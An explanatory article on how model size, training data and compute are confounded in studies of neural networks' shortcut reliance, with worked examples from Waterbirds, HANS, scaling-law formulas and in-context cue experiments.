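# Separating the effect of model size from the effect of training data in studies of shortcut reliance

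## Shortcuts and the quantities that grow together when models are scaled

Neural networks often learn shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but not in the cases the task should cover. Some networks built to diagnose pneumonia, for instance, relied on marks that identified the hospital. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account, in which shortcuts do well on ordinary benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. Other researchers use the terms "spurious correlations" or "Clever Hans behaviour", the latter after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the questioner's face.

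The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a correlation in the data from a model's use of that correlation, a distinction that the terms in its title tend to blur. The model's use of the correlation is called shortcut reliance, meaning how far its answers follow the shortcut when the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers.

It is hard to tell whether making a network larger reduces its reliance on shortcuts, because the larger network in a comparison was usually also trained on more data, or more varied data, and nearly always took more computation to train. Factors that change together like this are confounded, which means their effects can't be told apart.

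### Birds and backgrounds, sentences and shared words

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built an image dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting each one onto a new background. The task is to distinguish waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land, so the background predicts the label very well even though it isn't part of what makes a bird a waterbird or a landbird.

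The other 5% are counterexamples, meaning training examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. They make up about 240 of the 4,795 training images, and only 56 of them show a waterbird on land.

Worst-group error is the error rate on whichever combination of label and shortcut cue the model handles worst. A bird classifier that uses only the background gets 95% of the training images right. In the test set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, it gets half the images right and every waterbird on land wrong, so its worst-group error is 100%. The standard network that Sagawa and colleagues trained fitted every training image and reached 97.3% average test accuracy, with the groups weighted as in the training data. Its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%, a worst-group error of 40%.

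The second example is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the first entails the second. The usual training set is MNLI, about 393,000 sentence pairs from crowdworkers. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, noticed that when every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the answer in MNLI is usually "entailment", so a model can use word overlap as a shortcut. They counted 2,158 pairs that support this shortcut and 261 that contradict it. (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, counted 727 counterexamples, so the number evidently depends on how one matches words.) The shortcut correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it wrongly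 predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails it too.

McCoy and colleagues turned the observation into a test called HANS, which has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates, all with complete word overlap. In half of them the hypothesis follows from the premise, and in half it does not. HANS is a diagnostic set, a test set built so that following the shortcut gives wrong answers on a known part of it. A model that always follows the overlap shortcut scores 50% overall, the same as a model that guesses. Scoring the halves separately distinguishes the two, because the shortcut gives 100% on one half and 0% on the other. Four models trained on MNLI came close to that pattern, with nearly perfect accuracy where the answer was "entailment" and mostly under 10% where it was not. Crowdworkers scored only 76% on a sample of the same test, but they did about equally well on both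 halves.

Most models in this literature are first pretrained on a large general collection with a generic objective, such as filling in missing words, and then fine-tuned on a smaller labelled dataset for the task at hand. The Waterbirds network started from pretrained weights, as did BERT, the strongest of the four models in the HANS study. BERT was pretrained on 16 GB of text, and RoBERTa, a later model with the same architecture, on about 160 GB. Fine-tuning both on MNLI gives them the same 393,000 pairs, with the same counterexamples, but leaves the tenfold difference in pretraining text. A claim that two models were trained on the same data can therefore be true of fine-tuning and far from true of pretraining.

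### Size, data and compute

Model size, or parameter count (N), is the number of trained weights in a model, but studies differ on which weights they count. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) leaves out the embedding weights, which turn words into vectors, while later work mostly includes them. These weights make up a much larger share of a tiny model than of a large one, so a study that covers a wide range of sizes should state which count it uses.

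The amount of data can be measured in two ways. Tokens seen (D) is the amount of text processed in training, counting repeats, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For images, the equivalent is examples seen. Unique data (U) is the amount of distinct material, so D equals U times the number of passes. Training for 100 passes over Waterbirds gives a D of 479,500 examples, but U stays at 4,795, including only 56 images of waterbirds on land.

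With large language models, the gap between D and U is often small, though it varies across sources. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training went through the Wikipedia text 3.4 times but covered only 13% of the available computer code. The paper's table of sources implies that roughly 1.27 trillion of the training tokens were distinct.

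Data diversity, meaning how many different sources, contexts and patterns a given quantity of data contains, is harder to measure. The 261 MNLI counterexamples to the word-overlap shortcut show why diversity should be distinguished from quantity. McCoy and colleagues found that 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get all 133 right by learning a second shortcut about negation without giving up the first one, so about half of the counterexamples amount to a single reason to abandon word overlap.

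Last comes compute (C), the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For a dense transformer, the common language-model design in which every weight takes part in processing every token,

C ≈ 6ND.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each training token. Running a token forward through the network takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes about four. The approximation ignores some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, but Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with a full count for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found the two within about 10% of each other. For Chinchilla, it gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

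Because of this relation, changing N also changes compute, the amount of training data, or both. Doubling N doubles compute if the number of training tokens stays the same, and halves the number of tokens if compute stays the same.

Developers have changed how they balance model size and training data. In 2020 the advice for a tenfold larger budget was to make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as many tokens, and several of the largest models of the next two years, with 175 to 530 billion parameters, were all trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold budget, which works out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that this figure held under three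 different ways of counting parameters. The ratio minimises loss for a given training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers who want a small, cheap model now deliberately train it on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. A model's size is thus a poor guide to how much data it was trained on, and whether it suggests too much or too little depends on when and why someone built the model.

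### The loss formula

Hoffmann and colleagues also proposed a formula for how size and data together determine a language model's loss. The loss is the average penalty for predicting the next token badly, and lower is better. The formula reads

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

L₀ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would incur, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by limited model size, because even a perfectly trained transformer with N weights predicts less well than the ideal. The third is the loss added by stopping training after D tokens. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs.

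The first published constants were inaccurate because the fitting procedure had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and obtained L₀ = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values, doubling N cuts the size term by about 21%, and doubling D cuts the data term by about 22%. The table applies these values to Chinchilla and to Gopher, an earlier and larger model with a similar compute budget.

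| Model | N | D | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Gopher is four times as large as Chinchilla but comes out slightly worse, because its smaller training set raises the data term by more than its size lowers the size term. Attributing a difference between the two models on a shortcut test to size would overlook the fact that Chinchilla was trained on nearly five times as much data.

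The formula is only approximate because it adds the size and data terms, which implies that extra size helps by the same amount however much data there is. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that size and data interact, so that extra size lowers the loss more when there is also more data. They raise the sum of the two terms to a fitted power k before adding L₀, and k = 1 gives the original formula. On the largest runs in their own set of models, this cut the average prediction error from 5.2% to 0.7%.

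A more basic limitation for studying shortcuts is that L is an average over all text, and the formula has no term for diversity or for how often counterexamples appear. Loss can fall steadily while worst-group error stays the same or rises.

### Why it matters which factor did the work

Published results on model size and shortcut reliance are mixed. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) and *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) reported less reliance in larger language models. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reported more reliance in larger models, as did *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) for shortcuts placed in the prompt. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) found that vision-language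 models did worse on their worst group when only size increased.

Someone deciding whether to pay for a bigger model or for more photographs of ducks in fields needs to know which one reduces reliance on shortcuts. The answer also bears on a common explanation of shortcuts, that training favours simple solutions: if "water behind the bird" is easier to learn than the shape of a bill and both fit the data, the network tends to learn the water. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) develop a version of this idea in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They argue that a model large enough to memorise its training set can adopt the shortcut and memorise the exceptions, so reliance would rise with size. But reliance could also fall with size, because counterexamples to a shortcut are rare almost by definition and, according to *Why Larger Models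 Learn More* (2026), larger models pick up rare tasks that smaller ones miss, even when both see those tasks equally often in training.

Both predictions are about changing N while the data stay the same. Suppose a large image model relies less on the background than a small one, but was also trained on ten times as many pictures. Those pictures probably included many more waterbirds on land, which could reduce the model's reliance on the background whatever the effect of size. A trend caused by the data neither confirms nor refutes a theory about size. The same is true if the larger model relies more on the background because background and label were more strongly correlated in its data.

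The original HANS study already had this problem. BERT did noticeably better than the other three models on the word-overlap pairs, but it was also the only pretrained model. McCoy and colleagues said they could not rule out the extra data as the reason. A year later, Tu and colleagues compared several pretrained models and found higher HANS accuracy both in the larger models and in those pretrained on more text.

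## Deciding which effect of model size is being claimed

"Larger models rely less on shortcuts" is an incomplete claim because it doesn't say what the larger and smaller models had in common. There are at least four reasonable ways to complete it, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same networks.

In a fixed-data sweep, a researcher trains models of several sizes on the same set of examples. This comparison suits someone testing a theory about size itself. It also suits a hospital that has 5,000 labelled X-rays, expects no more, and must choose which network to train on them.

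The models may instead have been trained with the same amount of compute. The larger model then sees less data, because each example takes more compute to process. This comparison is the relevant one for a team that has rented a fixed number of chips for a month.

A study may also increase the training data along with model size, as in a compute-optimal family, where every model gets about 20 tokens per parameter. Someone forecasting how the next generation of models will behave usually wants to know this combined effect, since developers who scale up tend to increase both. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) covers 48 training budgets and five ratios of tokens to parameters, and its analysis begins with the models trained at 20 tokens per parameter.

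Finally, each model may have trained until it stopped improving. This comparison shows what a given size makes possible, however much compute training takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* has a separate formula for it, in which doubling the size of a fully trained model multiplies its loss by about 0.95. The same paper recommends stopping well short of that point to use compute efficiently, so the comparison describes language models that few developers would train. It suits fine-tuning better, because training to the end takes little compute. Even there, "stopped improving" is ambiguous, because a network can keep fitting its last few training examples long after its accuracy on new ones has levelled off. A large network may memorise counterexamples during that extra time.

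### Three slopes from one equation

A simple model shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose that shortcut reliance R, in percentage points, depends on model size and tokens seen in this way:

R = a + b·log₁₀ N + c·log₁₀ D

The coefficient b is the change in R when N rises tenfold with D fixed, and c is the change when D rises tenfold with N fixed. The equation assumes that R is linear in log N and log D, with no interaction between them. This is too simple, but it is enough to produce the disagreement.

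With fixed data, log₁₀ D is a constant, and the slope per tenfold increase in N is just b.

With fixed compute, C ≈ 6ND means that log₁₀ D = log₁₀(C/6) − log₁₀ N. Substituting this gives

R = a + c·log₁₀(C/6) + (b − c)·log₁₀ N

so the slope is b − c. The larger model gains whatever size brings and loses whatever a tenfold cut in data takes away.

With data in proportion to size, D = kN for some constant k, and log₁₀ D = log₁₀ k + log₁₀ N. Then

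R = a + c·log₁₀ k + (b + c)·log₁₀ N

and the slope is b + c.

Now let b = −1 and c = −4, so size and data both reduce reliance, but data reduce it more strongly. The table shows the effect of making a model ten times as large in each of the three ways, starting from 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens and a reliance of 40 points.

| Comparison | N | D | C | R | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
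| Starting model | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 40 | |
| Same data | 10 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 39 | −1 |
| Same compute | 10 billion | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 43 | +3 |
| Data in proportion | 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 35 | −5 |

Three research groups could therefore all measure correctly and conclude, respectively, that size barely matters, that bigger models rely on shortcuts more, and that scaling up is an effective remedy. The reversal at fixed compute happens whenever more data reduce reliance by more than extra size does. If size had no effect (b = 0), the compute-matched slope would be +4 and the slope along the family −4.

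The slope also depends on how the family's training data grows with model size. If D grows as N to the power k, the slope is b + kc. Hoffmann and colleagues' recommendation corresponds to k = 1, which gives b + c. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* had earlier recommended growing N as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27, which gives a k of about 0.37 and a slope of only −2.5. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) fitted a more flexible loss formula to about 1,000 language models and concluded that 20 tokens per parameter is right only for budgets of around 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations, with the best ratio rising steadily beyond that. That would put k above 1 and make the slope steeper than −5. The slope also depends on whether the horizontal axis is N or C. Along a fixed-ratio family, tenfold growth in N is hundredfold growth in compute, so −5 per tenfold N is −2.5 per tenfold C.

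The equation gives no slope for models that train until they stop improving. With c = −4, every tenfold increase in tokens would lower R by another four points without limit, but this comparison assumes that R eventually reaches a floor. The comparison therefore requires knowing how the floor depends on N, and whether a small model's floor is above levels that a large model can reach.

Gopher and Chinchilla are a compute-matched pair, and Hoffmann and colleagues tested both on Winogender, which asks which person a pronoun refers to. In its "gotcha" sentences, the right answer contradicts stereotypes about who does which job, so these sentences can serve as a small diagnostic set for a gender shortcut. Chinchilla, the smaller model, got 62.5% of them right for male pronouns and 76.7% for female pronouns, compared with 59.2% and 66.7% for Gopher. But Chinchilla was also better on the sentences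 where the stereotype helps. The gap in accuracy between the two kinds of sentence, which is closer to a measure of reliance on the shortcut, was 17.5 points in both models for male pronouns. For female pronouns, it was 9.1 points in Gopher and 5.8 in Chinchilla.

A larger difference appeared on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Earlier work had found larger models doing worse on it. Without examples in the prompt, Chinchilla scored 43.6% and Gopher 29.5%. Someone who saw only this pair might conclude that size does harm, but a positive b − c is equally compatible with size helping a little and data helping a lot. (The two models also differed in optimiser, tokeniser and the exact mixture of text, so even the compute-matched reading is approximate.)

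The comparisons sometimes agree. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that performance gaps between regional varieties of English shifted when size alone increased, and shifted similarly in compute-optimal models. Increasing tokens alone left the gaps almost unchanged, so c was close to zero and b, b − c and b + c were nearly equal.

### Why no design varies size alone

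It is tempting to ask for a study that changes model size and holds both data and compute fixed. For a dense transformer no such study is possible. Taking logarithms of C ≈ 6ND gives

log₁₀ C ≈ 0.78 + log₁₀ N + log₁₀ D

so any two of the quantities determine the third. There are three names but only two degrees of freedom. A fixed-data sweep is always a compute sweep as well, and if reliance falls along it, nobody can divide the credit between the extra weights and the extra arithmetic those weights perform.

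Controlling for compute therefore means that larger models get less data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of size. The same thing happens in a regression. If an analyst predicts R from log N and log C, the coefficient on log N is b − c, which is +3 in the example above. If the predictors are log N and log D, it is −1. With all three, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit equally well. Statistical software may still print an answer, because real compute figures deviate slightly from 6ND, but the answer will depend on those deviations.

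Mixture-of-experts models are an exception because they send each token through only some of their weights, called the active parameters. Compute follows the active count, so a designer can add total parameters while data and compute stay the same. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, compared such models at equal training compute and found that those with a larger inactive share reached a lower pretraining loss. But they did worse on reading comprehension than denser models with the same pretraining loss. The study did not measure shortcuts, but it gives reason to think that the number of weights and the arithmetic per token can affect behaviour separately. A claim about the "size" of these models therefore has to specify total or active parameters.

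### Unique data and diversity

Since D is U times the number of passes, P, compute is about 6NUP, and the data term in the equation for R should be split in two:

R = a + b·log₁₀ N + c₁·log₁₀ U + c₂·log₁₀ P

This matters most for compute-matched comparisons, because researchers can offset the extra compute of a larger model by using either fewer distinct examples or fewer passes over the data. Suppose that b = −1 and c₁ = −4 as before, but that repetition helps much less, with c₂ = −0.5. Using fewer distinct examples gives a slope of b − c₁ = +3, while making fewer passes gives b − c₂ = −0.5, so holding compute fixed does not determine even the sign of the slope.

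Repeated data do seem to be worth less than new data, at least for general performance. Ye, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models*, trained models on brain scans, with 2,585 to 63,401 distinct recordings and about 2 to 92 million parameters, and varied the length of training separately. They then tested how well the models' representations predicted things like age and diagnosis. At matched compute, more recordings helped more than a larger model did on eight of the twelve tasks. The other four were unresolved, and none clearly favoured size. To describe repetition they used a formula from earlier work on language models, which in the notation here is

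effective data = U·[1 + r·(1 − e^(−(P − 1)/r))]

The first pass over the data counts in full, and each later pass adds less, at a rate set by the constant r. With r = 10, eleven passes are worth about 7.3 datasets of new material. This correction, together with a similar one for model size, which contributed little, cut prediction error by 33.4% compared with treating every pass as new data.

Applying the formula to shortcut reliance would be risky. It treats repeated data as less useful but never harmful, whereas a large network that sees the same 56 waterbirds on land a hundred times may simply memorise them.

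Diversity can change while N, U, P and C all stay the same. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a quality score Q, between 0 and 1, to the loss formula, making the data term B/(D^β Q^γ). They suggest that low quality can come from noise, poor coverage, repetition or synthetic text. A single score is convenient for predicting average loss but too coarse for studying shortcuts, because two image collections could have the same Q and very different numbers of ducks in fields.

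*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, 2026) shows that the content of the training data can change shortcut reliance when model size is constant. Every model had 163 million parameters and had to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. With few task examples in the training mixture, the models first chose whichever name was more frequent, later chose by position in the question, and never got beyond these two shortcuts. With many task examples, they went straight from the frequency shortcut to solving the task.

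### When there is no single size effect

So far b has been one number, but size and data may interact in their effect on shortcut reliance, as they do for loss. To include an interaction, let n = log₁₀(N/N₀) and d = log₁₀(D/D₀), where N₀ and D₀ are a reference model size and amount of data, and write

R = a + b·n + c·d + g·n·d

The fixed-data slope is now b + g·d. With b = −1 and g = −1, a tenfold larger model has one point less reliance at the reference amount of data and two points less with ten times as much, but one point more with a hundredth as much. A claim about the effect of size therefore has to specify the amount of data. The compute-matched slope becomes b − c + g(d − n), and the slope along the family where d = n becomes b + c + 2gn, which keeps changing as the models grow.

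Interactions of this kind are common for loss and general performance. Li and colleagues found that the benefit of extra data depends on model size, which a sum of separate size and data terms cannot reproduce. Ye and colleagues fitted the equation above to their brain-scan tasks, using standardised variables. The average interaction was 0.123 halfway through training and 0.239 at the end, so larger models gained more from extra data. *LECAT* (2026), a study of how language models learn categories, reports that the best composition of training data also depends on model size.

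Michaelov and Bergen (2023) studied something closer to shortcuts in *Emergent Inabilities?*, using Pythia, a series of language models trained on the same text. They tested eight model sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each at eight points in training from 4 to 300 billion tokens, and regressed accuracy on log size, log tokens and their product. They used twelve tasks on which earlier work had found that larger models did worse. In one, Memo Trap, the model is told to end a famous quotation with an unusual word, so a model that just completes "Absence makes the heart grow" from memory gets it wrong. Accuracy on Memo Trap fell with both size and tokens, and it fell faster with tokens in larger models.

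The interaction was statistically significant in six of the twelve tasks, negative in five and positive in one. The significance is probably overstated, because the regression treats eight snapshots of one training run as independent observations. Still, the Memo Trap interaction was nearly as strong as the separate effects of size and tokens, and an average size effect would hide it.

The relationship also doesn't have to be a straight line. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes tasks on which performance falls with scale, reverses direction or shows no trend. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) re-examined eleven tasks on which larger models had done worse. When the researchers added PaLM, a model family reaching 540 billion parameters, performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, kept falling on four, and improved throughout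 on one. They tentatively suggest that medium-sized models are just capable enough to follow a misleading cue, while the largest can ignore it.

That is a good reason to report the range of sizes, but the curve does not isolate the effect of size. The smallest PaLM model, with 1 billion parameters, was trained on 40 billion tokens. The compute figure for the largest implies about 780 billion training tokens. Part of the curve may therefore reflect a twentyfold difference in data.

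Whether larger models rely more or less on shortcuts can also depend on the task. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) found that larger models were more prone to spurious correlations on tasks that were impossible to learn, in contrast to tasks that were merely difficult.

### Stating the claim

Many papers use "scale" for everything at once. McKenzie and Lyzhov (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, for example, define it as model size, training data and compute. This is a fair description of what developers increase from one generation to the next, but evidence about scale in this sense does not support a claim about size. A well-stated claim could follow this template:

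> Between [smallest] and [largest] parameters, a tenfold increase in model size changed [a measure of reliance on a named shortcut] by [amount and uncertainty]. [Tokens seen, unique data, data mixture and fine-tuning set] stayed fixed at [values], while [compute, or whatever else had to change] went from [value] to [value].

With invented results, a claim about the effect of model size might read: "Between 100 million and 10 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in model size lowered error by 6 points (95% interval 3 to 9) on the HANS pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong label. Every model was pretrained for one pass over the same 200 billion tokens and fine-tuned for three passes over the same MNLI pairs. Pretraining compute rose from 1.2 × 10²⁰ to 1.2 × 10²² operations." In a compute-matched comparison, the claim would list compute as fixed and token counts as changing. If the study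 used several amounts of data, the claim needs to give the effect of a tenfold increase in size for each amount, because an effect of 6 points at 200 billion tokens might be 2 points at 20 billion.

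## Measuring shortcut reliance fairly across model sizes

Whether shortcut reliance appears to rise or fall with model size can depend on how it is measured. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, had 28 language models forecast quantities in a simulated strategy game, such as the size of a treasury many turns ahead, and scored the forecasts by two standard rules. The Brier score measures accuracy at a single threshold, such as whether the treasury will exceed its earlier size. The continuous ranked probability score measures accuracy across the whole range of values forecast as likely. At the longest horizon, more capable models did better on the Brier score (a rank correlation of +0.45 with general capability) and worse on the continuous ranked probability score (−0.42). Their upper estimates were far too high when growth broke off, and the size of that error hardly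 affects a score based on a single threshold. The correlations still had opposite signs when the researchers computed both scores from the same forecasts.

That study ranked models by capability, not size. A simpler problem in shortcut studies is that the smallest models often can't do the task at all. A model that guesses follows neither the shortcut nor the intended rule. If researchers count guessing as resistance, reliance will seem to rise with size as soon as models become good enough to use the shortcut.

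### Three measures and what they miss

The most direct measure compares the two halves of a diagnostic set. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, call it the HEUR score, short for "heuristic":

HEUR = accuracy on shortcut-consistent examples − accuracy on shortcut-inconsistent examples

A model that always follows the shortcut scores 100 points, while one that never makes a mistake and one that guesses both score 0.

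A small calculation shows what the score leaves out. Suppose that a model choosing between two answers follows the shortcut on a share s of the examples, applies the intended rule on a share t, and guesses evenly on the rest. Then

accuracy on consistent examples = (1 + s + t)/2

accuracy on inconsistent examples = (1 − s + t)/2

The difference between the two accuracies is s, so HEUR measures how often the model follows the shortcut. But t cancels out, and recovering it requires adding the two accuracies and subtracting 1, which is possible only if the study reports both.

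This matters in practice. Bandel and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of ELECTRA, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases, then tested them on pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?", which share all their words but differ in meaning. After one pass of fine-tuning, the smaller model got 89.3% of the consistent pairs right and 17.5% of the inconsistent ones. The larger got 98.4% and 23.9%. It was better on both halves, yet its HEUR score was worse, 74.5 against 71.8. On the calculation above, the smaller model was guessing on about 21% of pairs and the larger on 3%. Among the answers that were not guesses, the shortcut accounts for 91% in the smaller model and 77% in the larger, so the trend reverses. (The opposite mistake is possible too: the smaller BERT model had a HEUR of only 18.5 on word overlap after longer training, but got just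 62.0% of the consistent pairs right.)

The calculation assumes that guesses are evenly split, which may not be true. In HANS, every consistent pair has the answer "entailment", so a model that answers "entailment" to everything gets a HEUR of 100 without comparing any words. Researchers need control examples without the cue to distinguish a response to word overlap from a habit of giving one answer.

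The second measure is the loss of accuracy when a misleading cue appears:

Drop = accuracy on ordinary test examples − accuracy on examples with a misleading cue

According to *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024), researchers mainly measure shortcut learning in prompts by changes in ordinary scores such as accuracy. A drop in accuracy is hard to compare between a small model that starts at 60% and a large one that starts at 90%, even when the small model is above chance.

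Effective robustness is an attempt to deal with this. It asks how much better a model does on shifted data than its ordinary accuracy would predict. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, define it as

ρ = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on ordinary data)

where β is a baseline fitted to a large collection of other models. The fit is a straight line once each accuracy x has been converted to log-odds, log(x/(1 − x)).

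The conversion helps, as an invented baseline shows in which the shift lowers every model's log-odds by 0.5. A model with 60% accuracy drops 12.4 points to 47.6%, while one with 90% accuracy drops 5.5 points to 84.5%. If the second model is larger, a plot of raw drops would make robustness appear to improve with size. Effective robustness is zero for both, because each does exactly as well under the shift as the baseline predicts from its ordinary accuracy.

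The measured effect of size can also depend on when during fine-tuning the models are tested. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned image models on the ImageNet photograph benchmark and, after every pass through the training data, tested them on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the benchmark's test set. Pretrained models had positive effective robustness partway through, with higher peaks in larger models and in those pretrained on more data, but it vanished by the end of fine-tuning, even though accuracy on both test sets was still rising. A study using ImageNetV2 would therefore find an effect of size at the peak but almost none at the end. On two other shifted test sets, some robustness remained at the end. None of these sets isolates one shortcut, so effective robustness is weak evidence about reliance on backgrounds, for example, unless the shifted images differ from the ordinary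 ones mainly in their backgrounds.

### Cues placed in prompts

*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) studied in-context learning, where a model learns a task from a few solved examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Each prompt had four labelled texts. The researchers added a cue, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to the end of every example with one of the two labels. They then added the same cue to test texts with the other label, so that a model following it would answer wrongly. They measured how far each model's accuracy fell compared with its accuracy on ordinary prompts and test data, and concluded that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts.

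The table gives two of their comparisons, film reviews (SST2) with the word cue and product reviews (CR) with the sentence cue. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | SST2, start | SST2, drop | CR, start | CR, drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-base | 50.21 | 0.21 | 52.38 | 42.52 |
| GPT2-large | 63.32 | 51.12 | 60.04 | 49.65 |
| OPT-1.3B | 90.08 | 5.75 | 90.08 | 49.76 |
| OPT-2.7B | 86.12 | 0.82 | 89.28 | 58.56 |
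| OPT-6.7B | 93.51 | 8.51 | 89.02 | 49.19 |
| OPT-13B | 96.03 | 20.63 | 92.27 | 34.58 |

On SST2, accuracy drops by 0.21 points for GPT2-base and 51.12 for GPT2-large. But GPT2-base started at 50.21% on a choice between two answers, which is about chance, so it had almost no accuracy to lose and its small drop does not show resistance to the shortcut. The paper nevertheless uses this pair of models as its first evidence that the drop grows with model size, averaging the word-cue drops over three datasets to get 1.04 points for GPT2-base and 33.71 for GPT2-large.

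In the CR column, GPT2-base starts near chance and still loses 42.52 points. It can fall that far because the two test sets have different mixes of labels. A model that gives every review the same answer, without responding to the cue, scores about 50% on the ordinary set, which contains both labels, but either 0% or 100% on the cue set, which contains only one.

In two checks, Tang and colleagues found that putting the cue only in the prompt changed accuracy by less than five points in nearly every case, and that putting it only in the test texts changed accuracy by less than four. But accuracy over both labels can stay at 50% while a model switches from always answering "positive" to always answering "negative". They did not test the same cued prompts on the same one-label texts with and without the cue in the texts.

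Near-chance starting accuracy can't explain the OPT results, since all four models start above 85% on SST2. From the smallest model to the largest, their drops on SST2 are 5.75, 0.82, 8.51 and 20.63 points, which suggest more reliance in the largest model but not a steady rise. Averaged over all four of the paper's classification datasets, the drops for the word cue are 8.8, 5.4, 9.4 and 18.9 points. For the sentence cue, they are nearly flat at 29.6, 30.9, 29.5 and 32.9 points, and on CR the 13B model drops least of all six models. The evidence for a trend within OPT therefore comes mostly from the largest model's results with the word cue.

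The number of examples in the prompt may also have contributed to this result. With the sentence cue on SST2, the three smaller OPT models had their largest drops with two examples, whereas the 13B model had its largest with four, the number used in the main experiments.

OPT-1.3B is larger than GPT2-large but loses only 5.75 points on SST2, while GPT2-large loses 51.12. Within each family, the largest model drops most on this test, but every OPT model tested is larger than GPT2-large and drops less. The families also differ in their training text, so comparing across families doesn't isolate size any better than comparing within one. A single line through all six data points would mix two different trends.

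Another result in the paper suggests the opposite. In a task of extracting a film director's name, the researchers marked the directors' names in the prompt with a cue, then put the same cue around an actor's name in the test text. The OPT models all started with scores between 80.7% and 82.9%, so their drops are easy to compare. With a word as the cue, the drops were 15.60, 13.94, 6.79 and 6.60 points, from the smallest model to the largest.

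The original claim still has some support. Song and colleagues cite several other studies that found more shortcut use in larger models, and suggest that larger models are better at learning new links between inputs and labels from a prompt, including misleading ones. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently?* uses a mathematical analysis of simplified transformers to explain why larger models are more sensitive to noise in the prompt. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues examined Cerebras-GPT and Pythia models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that larger models were better at ignoring false claims in the context but worse at ignoring irrelevant words. The effect of model size may therefore depend on the kind of cue.

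### Hindsight Neglect

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse, produced a similar case. In Hindsight Neglect, a winning task, a model judges whether someone was right to take a bet. In all ten solved examples in the prompt, the good bets won and the bad bets lost, so checking whether the person won works as a shortcut. The final question breaks this pattern. In one version, David had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he won. The bet's expected value was −$46.70, so the right answer is that he should not have taken it.

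McKenzie and Lyzhov report that all the model families started near 50% accuracy and fell below it at around 10²² training operations. GPT-4 later scored 100%. Wei and colleagues found that PaLM's accuracy was 46.7% at 1 billion parameters, 20.0% at 8 billion, 44.8% at 62 billion and 88.3% at 540 billion.

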